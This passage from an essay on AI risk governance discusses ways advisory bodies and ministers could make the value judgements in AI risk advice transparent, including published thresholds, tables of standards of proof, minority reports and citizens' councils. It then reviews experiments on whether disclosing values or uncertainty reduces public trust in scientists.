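*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* quotes a rule from the Codex Alimentarius, a set of international food standards, that makes "the risk manager, not the risk assessors" responsible for deciding what uncertainty means for a decision. AI bodies could adopt the same rule. It would identify who has to answer for that judgement, but it would not require that person to disclose how they weighed the risks.

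Ministers could make the values behind advice visible by stating their objectives before they receive it. For example, a minister could announce that the government will act if there is more than a one in ten chance that a new model would let novices carry out a serious attack. Advisers would then know what risk the minister would tolerate, whereas SAGE had to guess. However, politicians have little to gain from announcing a number that opponents can later use against them, and companies might aim to score just below the limit. Even so, this remedy does the most to improve accountability, because it gives the largest value judgement to someone voters can remove.

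Advisers can publish their own value assumptions. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for England's health service, did this for many years by stating that it normally considered a treatment good value if it cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of healthy life. Many people thought the figure too low or too high, but they knew which figure they were disputing. AISI has no such figure, and setting one would be harder for catastrophes that have never happened than for medical treatments. It could at least publish how much risk to outsiders it accepts in its own tests.

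Another option is to report what follows from the same evidence under several standards of proof. Suppose testers think there is a 5% to 20% chance that a model is dangerous. The warning formula then gives these results:

| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Threshold for a warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | No warning |
| 9 | 10% | Depends on where in the range the true probability lies |
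| 24 | 4% | Warning |

A minister who chooses the first or last row can decide at once, because no probability within the range would change the answer. A minister who chooses the middle row has a good reason to pay for more tests. The table therefore separates disputes about values from disputes that more evidence could settle. Its weakness is that a minister who has already made up their mind can pick whichever row suits them, though only in public.

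Minority reports help when experts disagree. The UN Panel lets members print objections in its reports, but none did so in the first. Members may not want to seem difficult, and it is hard to tell whether their silence means agreement. The FDA's drug committees deal with this by having all members vote at the same time and then explain their votes for the record, so nobody has to volunteer as the dissenter. This method suits a yes-or-no question better than a report with hundreds of findings, and a vote count can make a poorly supported objection look as credible as a well-supported one.

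Members of the public could also help set the standard. NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 people in 2002 to advise it on moral questions, such as whether age should affect who receives treatment. A similar group could discuss how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one, which requires no knowledge of cybersecurity. It would have to meet long before a crisis. The people who choose its members and write its briefing papers could influence its conclusions. Ministers could reject its advice, but they would have to explain why.

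### Does openness cost trust?

Advisers may worry that people will trust them less if they admit to value judgements. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested this with 494 American adults, who read a slide by a fictional scientist about BPA, a chemical used in plastics. Some versions stated that the scientist prioritised economic growth or public health. Participants rated the scientist's honesty, competence and similar qualities on a seven-point scale. Ratings fell by 0.75 points for the scientist who favoured growth and by 0.31 for the one who favoured health.

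The conclusion mattered more, with the scientist scoring 1.05 points higher for finding that BPA was harmful than for finding that it was not. Stating values barely lowered the score when readers shared the scientist's values and the conclusion went against those values. But these subgroups were small, the participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and Elliott and colleagues called the results exploratory. Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the experiment in *Values disclosures and trust in science* and found no evidence that stating values reduced trust, or that readers placed more trust in scientists who shared their values.

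Open advocacy does not always reduce trust either. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a research finding to a call for a particular policy. His credibility fell when he called for more nuclear power stations but not when he made any of the other statements, including a call for limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants. This suggests that readers objected to the nuclear policy more than to advocacy itself.

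Stating uncertainty reduces trust slightly, and the size of the effect depends on the wording. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with a total of 5,780 people; one of the experiments ran on the BBC's news website. Giving a numerical range around a figure, such as the number of unemployed people, reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Saying in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. An AI body that writes "may" and "could" without a scale may therefore lose more trust than one that gives a range.

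*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave both benefits and harms. British readers trusted the balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines as much as the persuasive one, and trusted the balanced message about nuclear power more. But the persuasive message about nuclear power won more support for it. An institute that wants ministers to act may be tempted to give up some trust to win more support. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust* also supports openness, since people in three studies trusted a scientist more if they had read a description of the scientist as intellectually humble.

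These experiments mostly measured reactions to a short text by a stranger. Nobody had deceived the participants before, and no opponent was publicly attacking the scientist, so the results cannot tell us what would happen if AISI published its value assumptions for several years and newspapers quoted the most alarming ones. Still, the experiments show that openness is unlikely to destroy trust by itself, and the case of the 1980 American diet report suggests that concealment can be worse once critics discover it.

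The largest recent survey, published by Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues in 2025, suggests a different weakness. Among 71,922 people in 68 countries, average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a five-point scale, and 52% thought scientists should be more involved in making policy. Most considered scientists competent, but only 42% thought scientists paid attention to other people's views. Publishing value assumptions would not change that impression unless advisers also let people dispute them and showed what they had revised as a result.
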